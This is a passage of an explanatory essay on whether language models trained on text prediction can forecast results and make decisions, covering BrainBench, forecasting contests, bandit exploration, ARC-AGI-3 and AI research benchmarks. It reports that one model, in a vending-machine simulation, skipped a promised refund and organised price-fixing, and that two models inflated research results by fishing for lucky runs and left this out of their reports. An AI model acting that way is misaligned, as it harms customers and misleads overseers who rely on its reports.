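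To check the rankings, the researchers repeated the exercise using only abstracts published before various past dates. Within five years of those dates, scientists had studied the 50 top-ranked materials as thermoelectrics about eight times as often as materials chosen at random from those not yet studied for this purpose. This measures what scientists chose to study rather than what works, so the method could score well partly by predicting research trends. But the vectors came from word prediction alone, so this is better evidence for the strong version of the claim than most results from modern chat models.

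### Choosing the less surprising result

Word vectors can suggest a promising material but can't predict how a particular experiment will turn out. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can. Its benchmark, BrainBench, uses 2023 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the original abstract.

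The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version and counted the one with the lower perplexity, and therefore the lower prediction loss, as the model's choice. They didn't ask the models which version was real. This method is about as direct a test as one could design of judging by "what sounds right".

A small difference in perplexity can mean a large difference in probability. Suppose two versions of a 300-token abstract have perplexities of 8.0 and 8.2. Their average losses differ by ln(8.2/8.0), or about 0.025 per token. Over the whole abstract the difference is about 7.4, so the model assigns the first version e^7.4, or about 1,600, times the probability of the second.

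On 200 of these pairs, 15 models averaged 81.4 per cent accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When Luo and colleagues counted only the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise for each abstract, the neuroscientists' accuracy rose to 66.2 per cent. The models did better than the neuroscientists in all five subfields, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

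The experts had ten years' experience on average, but some were doctoral students or had not yet started a doctorate. They also worked from an abstract in an online study, without the time or reading they would put into planning an experiment. The models therefore beat neuroscientists' quick judgements, but they might not beat a specialist who had spent a week on the question.

Results on BrainBench are some of the best evidence for the strong version of the claim. Base models scored about 3 percentage points higher than versions of the same models trained for conversation or to follow instructions. Post-training seems to have damaged a useful ability, as with GPT-4's time series forecasts. The models also needed no examples of the task.

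Luo and colleagues fine-tuned one base model, Mistral 7B, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which raised its accuracy by 3 per cent. The fine-tuning used next-token prediction, so the model became better at judging results by learning to predict more of the relevant literature.

### What else could explain the scores

The most obvious worry is that the models saw the test abstracts during training, since scientists often post a paper online months before a journal publishes it. To check for this, Luo and colleagues compared each text's perplexity with how well zlib, a compression program, could shrink it. If a text is hard for zlib to compress but easy for a language model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address, which appears in many places online, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

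However, this check is poor at detecting whether a particular abstract was in the training data. For some of the models, the researchers knew which scientific papers had been in the training data, and those papers scored much like papers that had not. Luo and colleagues suggest, and may be right, that models store a paper that appears only once in training as a general pattern, without memorising it.

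Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, which had had less time to get into training data. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and everything in BrainBench, and it still outscored the experts.

The models probably did not succeed just because the altered versions were worse written. If they had, they should have done nearly as well with only the sentences that contained the changes. They did much worse, and their accuracy also fell when the surrounding sentences came from other studies in the same subfield. A second set of 100 pairs, with alterations by GPT-4, gave similar results. The machine-written version was always the wrong answer in that set, so any tendency of language models to prefer machine-written text would have lowered their scores.

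The influence of hindsight is harder to remove. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and tend to choose background that leads up to it. An altered result may fit that background slightly less well, and a model could detect the mismatch with little knowledge of the brain. The instructions for altering abstracts said to avoid changes that the rest of the text would give away, but nobody rewrote the opening sentences. The comparison is still fair, because the human experts had the same clues and used them less well. But a model might do worse with only a plan written before the experiment, which is what a scientist would have when deciding whether to run it.

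*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) adds a curious result. Models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. This is less strange than it seems, because the probability of a whole text can be split up in either direction:

p(methods) × p(results | methods) = p(results) × p(methods | results)

A perfect predictor would therefore choose the same version whichever direction it read the text in. The finding does count against the idea that the models reason forwards from methods to results, as a scientist might. Luo and colleagues likewise suspect that predicting neuroscience results depends on combining many weak and noisy signals, and that step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help much. They expect the approach to work less well in fields that depend on deduction, such as mathematics.

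The abstracts that were difficult for the models also differed from those that were difficult for the experts. The correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between models, but only 0.15 between models and people. A second model therefore adds much less information than it seems to, and a person may add more. The models were also right more often when the difference in perplexity was large, so that difference can serve as a measure of confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combines people's answers with models', giving more weight to whichever is more confident. According to Luo and colleagues, the combination is more accurate than either alone on BrainBench.

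### Predicting which research ideas will work

AI research is a natural next test because most papers compare methods on standard benchmarks, so the results are fairly objective. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which of two ideas will do better, using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and a program that finds relevant papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time and beat a group of human experts by a large margin.

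A system like this could score well by learning a shallow rule, such as that the more complicated idea usually performs better. Wen and colleagues used tests written by people and by language models to check whether such superficial features affected its predictions, and concluded that they didn't explain its accuracy. The system was also 63.6 per cent accurate on unpublished ideas, some of which an AI system had proposed. Testing on unpublished ideas guards against contamination better than any perplexity check, because there were no published results to memorise.

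*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that fairly small models, fine-tuned on a large set of comparisons between research ideas, matched or outperformed frontier models. The data came from public leaderboards, so errors in those rankings could have affected both training and testing. The study covered only language processing, and the researchers have not yet measured how much their model would help someone choose which ideas to pursue.

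These results support the weak version more than BrainBench does, because the models learned from examples of which ideas had succeeded. They are also much less impressive in absolute terms, since a system that is right 64 per cent of the time still picks the worse idea in more than a third of cases. Such a system could help rank a long list of cheap experiments, but a laboratory would be unwise to cancel a promising project because of its prediction.

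### Forecasting world events

Contamination is easiest to rule out when nobody knows the answer yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests on questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Both a forecaster's score and a language model's prediction loss depend on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or *bots*, in its FutureEval contests. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them, and chose the bots for the team based on their results on other questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. A negative score means the professionals did better.

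| Contest | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) explains in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the last gap is too small, compared with the variation between questions, to show which team was better. The difference between spring and summer could also easily be due to chance. But a 20-point gap had almost closed within about a year.

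Teams with nearly equal average scores can have different strengths. In spring, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The professionals also did better in the individual rankings than in the team scores. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest in which people and bots compete directly. It has about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was leading the summer contest and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year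 earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good forecasting records. This third comparison is less secure because the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

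Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that an AI that relies on market prices "will move when the market moves", even when the market is overreacting to the news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but an AI that repeats a market's price can indeed score well on this kind of test without having found anything that traders missed. The FutureEval contests partly prevent such copying by hiding the professionals' forecasts, though bots can still find other people's opinions and prices online.

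Tests on past events are harder to interpret than live contests. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that a model with more recent training data has an advantage even if the data doesn't include the outcomes. The data covers more of the news of the period, which helps the model search for the right things.

### What the forecasting systems add to a language model

The bots in these contests do more than continue a question with a likely answer. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give a language model a summary of recent news and the exact conditions that will settle the question. They prompt the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome could come about, and to give extra weight to the status quo. In 2025, Metaculus described bots of this type that searched once, forecast five times and combined the five answers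 into one submission.

Running a model several times reduces the effect of an unlucky answer, but it can't correct an error the model makes every time. Combining different bots has a similar limit, as the work on transcendence suggests. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.1 against the professionals, while the team of the best ten scored −0.3.

In mid-2025, one of the simple bots came second, and Metaculus concluded that the underlying model mattered more than the software built around it. In late 2025, Metaculus found that this software made a much larger difference once every entrant used a leading model. In the spring 2026 contest, none of the simple bots reached the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several searches and research tools in parallel, examines the web pages that will settle a question, and combines several forecasts, though Metaculus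 warns against treating this description as an explanation of its success.

It isn't clear which part of that software matters most. Eleven of Metaculus's spring bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and Metaculus found no clear difference between their scores. This suggests the choice of search service matters little, but it doesn't show how well the model would have done without search.

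The contests are therefore strong evidence that systems built on text prediction can match very good human judgement about future events, but weak evidence that text prediction alone is enough. The leading models have also had extensive post-training, and the bots get fresh information that pretraining could not supply.

### Predicting a result and proposing the question

In each of these tests, a person or another system has already done part of the work. BrainBench supplies an experiment and two possible results, and Metaculus supplies a question with precise rules for settling it. Swanson's achievement was to ask whether fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. Once someone had asked, a doctor with both sets of papers could easily have seen why it might.

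A good predictor can still help find questions if another program generates many candidates for it to rank. Wen and colleagues propose using their system to train models that generate ideas. The system's accuracy on unpublished ideas is encouraging, but ranking cannot produce an idea better than the best candidate on the list. A predictor that learned from past successes may also rank the most original ideas low, because they resemble those successes least.

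Luo and colleagues suggest that confirming a result a model predicted with high confidence may be only a small advance, while a result that contradicts such a prediction may reveal an error in the literature. If scientists ran only the experiments that a model predicted would succeed, they would miss these contradictions. BrainBench's average score counts routine findings and breakthroughs equally, so it doesn't show how well models predict the surprising results that matter most.

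Choosing an experiment or a policy also requires *conditional* forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question whether AI systems can make these as well as they make ordinary ones. His example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasting contests can't easily test conditional forecasts, because if the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what the market would have done if they had won.

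## Tests of language models as decision-makers

A model that makes its own choices can learn from their results. But it also faces two difficulties that a model that only forecasts doesn't: its choices become part of the text from which it predicts, and it learns little about options it never tries.

### When a predictor believes its own guesses

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue that a model can't act well just by doing what it predicts an expert would do if the expert knows something the model doesn't, even if the model predicts the expert well. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The model trains on records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

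The model is a perfectly good predictor of these records. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. Now suppose the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random and opens box 1. In every record where someone opened box 1, the prize was there:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = 1

The model now predicts with certainty that it will win, although it will find the frog half the time. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

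Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*. In the theory of causation, an intervention is a change imposed from outside, which gives no information about what came before it. With "do" marking an intervention, the calculation becomes

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

In the paper's words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects", so the model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

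The delusion does more harm when choices repeat. A *multi-armed bandit* is a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. In the paper's version, the best of five arms pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model that knows nothing about the arms pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best was 20 per cent before the pull, and it should now be lower:

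own pull as an intervention: (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

own pull as evidence: (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33

The deluded model, which takes its own pulls as evidence, becomes more confident in arm 3 because it pulled that arm, even though it lost. It is then more likely to pull arm 3 again, which raises its confidence further. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The deluded model settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one of these, it pulled the same arm 19 times and won only five of the 20 rounds. The version that treated its pulls as interventions tried several arms and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of every run.

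The paper opens with an example of how something similar can happen in conversation. An imagined fast-food assistant keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer has told it the menu is tacos. In the training data, a sentence such as "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" usually comes from someone who has read the menu. When the model writes that sentence itself, the sentence becomes part of the text the model continues from, and the model may treat it as evidence about the menu. A hallucinated birthday could mislead a model in the same way for the rest of its answer.

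The argument also implies that the method that let language models balance a pole may not work for other tasks. The method was to write down a high score and let the model continue with moves to match. Suppose the records come from gamblers, some at high-paying machines and some at low-paying ones. Most of the records with huge winnings come from high-paying machines, where betting heavily made sense. A model that continues from "huge winnings" will therefore bet heavily at any machine. The method worked for the pole because the physics was the same in every attempt.

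### Why recordings aren't enough

Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, a training method that avoids the delusion. The model makes a choice, and an expert who can see the hidden facts then says what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, but the interaction continues from the model's own choice. The model thus learns what an expert would do after the model's own earlier choices.

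This requires an expert who is present during training. A recording can't take the expert's place, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the person recorded had made the model's choice instead. More recordings of the same kind don't solve this. Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem.

Most human writing comes from people who knew things they didn't write down, so this is a serious objection to the strong version of the claim. But it doesn't apply if the model can see everything the expert saw, as it can in chess, and it matters little if the model's observations soon reveal what was hidden. The paper doesn't measure how much this problem affects real language models. A model trained on varied text may learn to recognise when the preceding sentences came from someone who was guessing.

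Reinforcement learning offers a solution in the weak version, because the model acts and gets feedback from outside itself. A model that always relied on its first guess would score badly on tasks like the five-armed machine, so training would discourage this behavior.

### Settling too early

Slot-machine problems are also a standard test of *exploration*, which means trying an option to learn about it even though another currently looks better. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, described the problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 as a row of buttons with unknown chances of paying out. The harder version had five buttons, one of which paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Each prompt included the results so far, and the model chose the next button. The models had been post-trained, but not for this task.

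The models usually settled on one button too early. The best button fails on its first two presses 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and a model that then stops pressing it will not gather the evidence that it is the best. The only arrangement that led to satisfactory exploration used GPT-4 with a prompt that encouraged exploration, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and replaced the raw history with a summary of how often the model had pressed each button and how often that button had succeeded. In problems more complex than this one, someone would have to know which summary to provide.

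There are well-known rules for exploring. One of them, called *upper confidence bound*, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of this button. The second term is a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer presses. If button A has paid 6 times out of 10 and button B once out of 2, A scores 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B scores 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08. The rule chooses B although A has the better average, because two presses give very little information about B.

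A language model can state this rule correctly and still not follow it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, by prompting the models to state the rule, calculate the scores and then act on them. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, reasoned correctly 87 per cent of the time. Even after correct reasoning, it chose the option with the best average so far 58 per cent of the time and the option with the best calculated score only 21 per cent of the time. The researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

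They also found *frequency bias*, a tendency to repeat whichever option appears most often in the prompt, even if its reward is low. The bias was strongest in the smallest model. It closely resembles the self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' simulation, though it could also come from a simpler tendency to continue repetitive text.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on reasoning that the models had written themselves. The models explored more, the gap between their reasoning and their actions narrowed, and their tic-tac-toe play improved. Having a program try every option once before the model took over helped even more. The largest model then did almost as well as the upper-confidence rule. Its main weakness was therefore in gathering information, which it could use fairly well once it had it.

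Exploration is harder when there are too many options to try them all. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that language models were worse than simple linear regression at choosing the best option from past results, but useful for suggesting which options to try when the options had meaningful descriptions. Knowledge from text ought to help with such suggestions, since a model trained on text about cooking can propose sensible recipes to test but has no such advantage with unlabelled buttons.

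### Games without instructions

These models are now old, and interactive games are a better test of how current models explore. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles that earlier models mostly failed, is a collection of turn-based games with no instructions. The player must find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games.

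In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Its score depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness carried forward only the notes the model selected. The other harness also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories to fit.

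| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning at each step helped a great deal when the model had only its notes, but made no clear difference when it also had access to its earlier reasoning. Preserving that reasoning was also cheaper, with the best run costing about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best run with notes alone.

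Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the software. This overstates the software's role, because the reasoning it preserved was the model's own. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game. But the comparison shows that a low score can come from the way a model is set up. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

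*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with this kind of harness by December. In the separate competition for open-source systems that run without internet access, the winning team scored 72.56 per cent.

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. These rules are a world model in the sense relevant to decisions, because GPT-6 Astra could use them to work out the results of actions before taking them. The taxi and orbit models had no comparable way to write down a rule and check it.

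*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open system that carries out such exploration. The agent, built on the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. It makes a guess about the game's rules, tests it with a short series of actions, and records the result in files it can consult later. The files keep confirmed rules separate from rejected guesses. This has much the same effect as Ortega and colleagues' remedy, because the agent treats a guess as knowledge only after testing it in the game.

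Nobody trained the agent's weights on the test games or taught it an exploration policy, so it learned each game entirely from text in its prompts and files. But its exploration doesn't come from pretraining alone, because Frieder compressed the model with further training, and one of the selected versions also used weights from reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra also had extensive post-training. The scores therefore support the weak version of the claim. They are also evidence against the view that a system that produces one token at a time can't explore.

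### Running a business for a year

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, tests business decisions whose effects can last for months. A model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500, and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and restock the machine. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro. Both results were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make.

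Some models trusted their suppliers too much. GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, and bought drinks at prices that left little room for profit. Opus 4.6 bargained much harder, but it promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and it organised price-fixing when it competed with other machines. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so its dishonesty came more from pursuing that goal too literally than from a mistake in pursuing it. A real business that behaved this way could lose its customers or end up in court.

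These models had extensive post-training, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer evidence on whether models improve with experience comes from EBR-bench, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models play a board game ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. Earlier models could play the game but improved little with practice, which is a serious handicap for a model that runs a business.

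### Choosing experiments

Research is a demanding test of decision-making because experiments are expensive and their results are uncertain. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining or making a model resist harmful prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

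Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The main measure is

efficiency = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

where both times are for reaching the same score. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached in 40, its efficiency is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied enormously between tasks. GPT-4, from 2023, averaged 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 also cost about $282, including the computing, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

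This measure rewards speed more than quality. If a model passes the expert's final score, its efficiency depends on how soon it does so, not on how far it exceeds that score. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the link between predicting and choosing, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61 on the paper's scale, and random variation accounted for at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between the two. Models can therefore choose better than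 the experts did even when their predictions are fairly rough, perhaps because ruling out the worst experiments saves a lot of time.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than chance. The best human researchers began by repeating an experiment to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through. The experts usually changed one thing at a time.

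The tasks also gave models a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave only a general description of the aim. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not attempted this harder version. But one would expect a drop, since a researcher without a score must first decide what counts as progress.

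### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had been exposed to the paper that introduced this method.

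On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but it also made training much slower. In the same amount of time, the part that followed the task's rules achieved only 15 per cent, and even this seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Both noted in their working that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. The reports would have misled anyone who relied on them to decide what to do next.

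Newer models didn't match the human method, even though their pretraining data probably described it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score among the models by rebuilding part of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Success therefore depended on carrying out the idea correctly and continuing after early experiments failed, as well as recalling it.

### How both results can hold

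A model can choose experiments more efficiently than experts in one test and still fail to invent a method in another, because the tests have different requirements. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most used a standard recipe or combined published techniques, and a few changed a technique substantially. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did the experts' submissions, so doing well didn't require one. In Epoch AI's test, the task was to invent a new method.

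TasteVal and Epoch AI also use different human standards. TasteVal compares a model with the best of a few experts, who had 40 hours of computing on one task. Epoch AI compared its models with a published method chosen after it was known to work. Many researchers were looking for better training methods at the same time, and most of their ideas presumably failed, so a typical expert given 3,000 hours of GPU time might not have matched the published method either. Epoch AI's models fell short of a good human discovery, which is a higher standard than an ordinary human attempt.

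Programming skill seems less likely to explain the difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 both choose the experiments and write the code, its efficiency was 0.80, close to its 0.84 with a separate coding agent. But their tasks were much smaller than Epoch AI's, and the failures of models that knew the human method suggest that execution becomes a problem in longer projects.

Chance variation probably matters more. In TasteVal, scoring is fast and has little noise, and a hidden test set decides the final result, so a lucky run helps less. Epoch AI's task gave the models more opportunity to report luck as progress, whether by mistake or deliberately. Some of the gap may also reflect which models took part, since Opus 5.5, which did best on TasteVal, wasn't one of the two that Epoch AI asked to invent a method.

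All of these models had extensive post-training. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that developers may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments. If so, the models' ability to choose them is a by-product of more general improvement. That would be a striking case of transfer, but it wouldn't show whether the ability came from predicting text or from later training on other tasks.

Broader tests also show that current models do better when the goal is well defined. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 models on 45 AI research tasks, scoring how much of the gap they closed between a working baseline and the best possible result. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 29.7 per cent, and no model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pretraining tasks. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the best possible result can be a target such as zero loss,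 which no predictor can reach on partly unpredictable text. Even so, the scores show that the models have plenty of room to improve.

Choosing which question to study is harder to test because there may be no score. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

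Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE that uses the judgement of experienced researchers as a substitute for a score. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and records which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. But other researchers would agree with these choices only an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and a preferred proposal may not turn out to be the better one. A model that recognised a good project most researchers overlook would lose points for choosing it.

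## Whether better text prediction brings greater ability, and what later training adds

Current models have had both pretraining and extensive post-training, so their scores on decision tests can't show which stage produced the ability. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the prediction loss of their base models over more than three years. Anyone can now compare those losses with the capabilities of the finished models, which helps to separate the effects of the two stages.

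### The loss records

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures to support the view that later methods mostly bring out abilities that prediction has already built. The figures show the models' loss on company code they had not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results.

These numbers are easier to picture as perplexities:

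GPT-3.5: e^0.99 ≈ 2.7

the later model: e^0.76 ≈ 2.1

GPT-3.5's uncertainty at each token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options, and the later model's to a choice among about 2.1. This small difference adds up over a passage. Over 100 tokens of code, the later model's total loss is 23 lower, so it gives the passage e^23, or about 10 billion, times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

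Most of the recent fall in loss came suddenly. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With only 13 models, the ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and other reasonable fits put it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on work at the evaluation group METR.

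In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists its values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models in 2024 and early 2025, and then to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so these numbers don't show that Fable 5.2 predicts better than an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years.

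Larger training runs don't seem to be the main cause, at least at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less. Kaplan credits better algorithms.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that loss doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and that it may give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for. But researchers can't tell from loss which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

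A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better score on a particular test. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question from 0.30 to 0.35. Its loss on that answer falls from 1.20 to 1.05. But if the probability of one wrong option rises from 0.25 to 0.40, that option becomes more likely than the right answer, and the model now gets the question wrong.

### The same loss, different abilities

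Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from comparing loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
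| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict code almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3, which are *reasoning models*, to write out long chains of working before they answer. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a rule that limited models by their loss (prediction error) would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the stronger model.

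The same table also contains evidence for Pachocki's side. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores 10 points higher. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lower loss either, because GPT-4.5 is newer and its post-training may have been better.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively. An unreleased model from August 2026 predicts text slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 (a loss of 0.238 against 0.243) but scores slightly lower (175.8 against 177.4).

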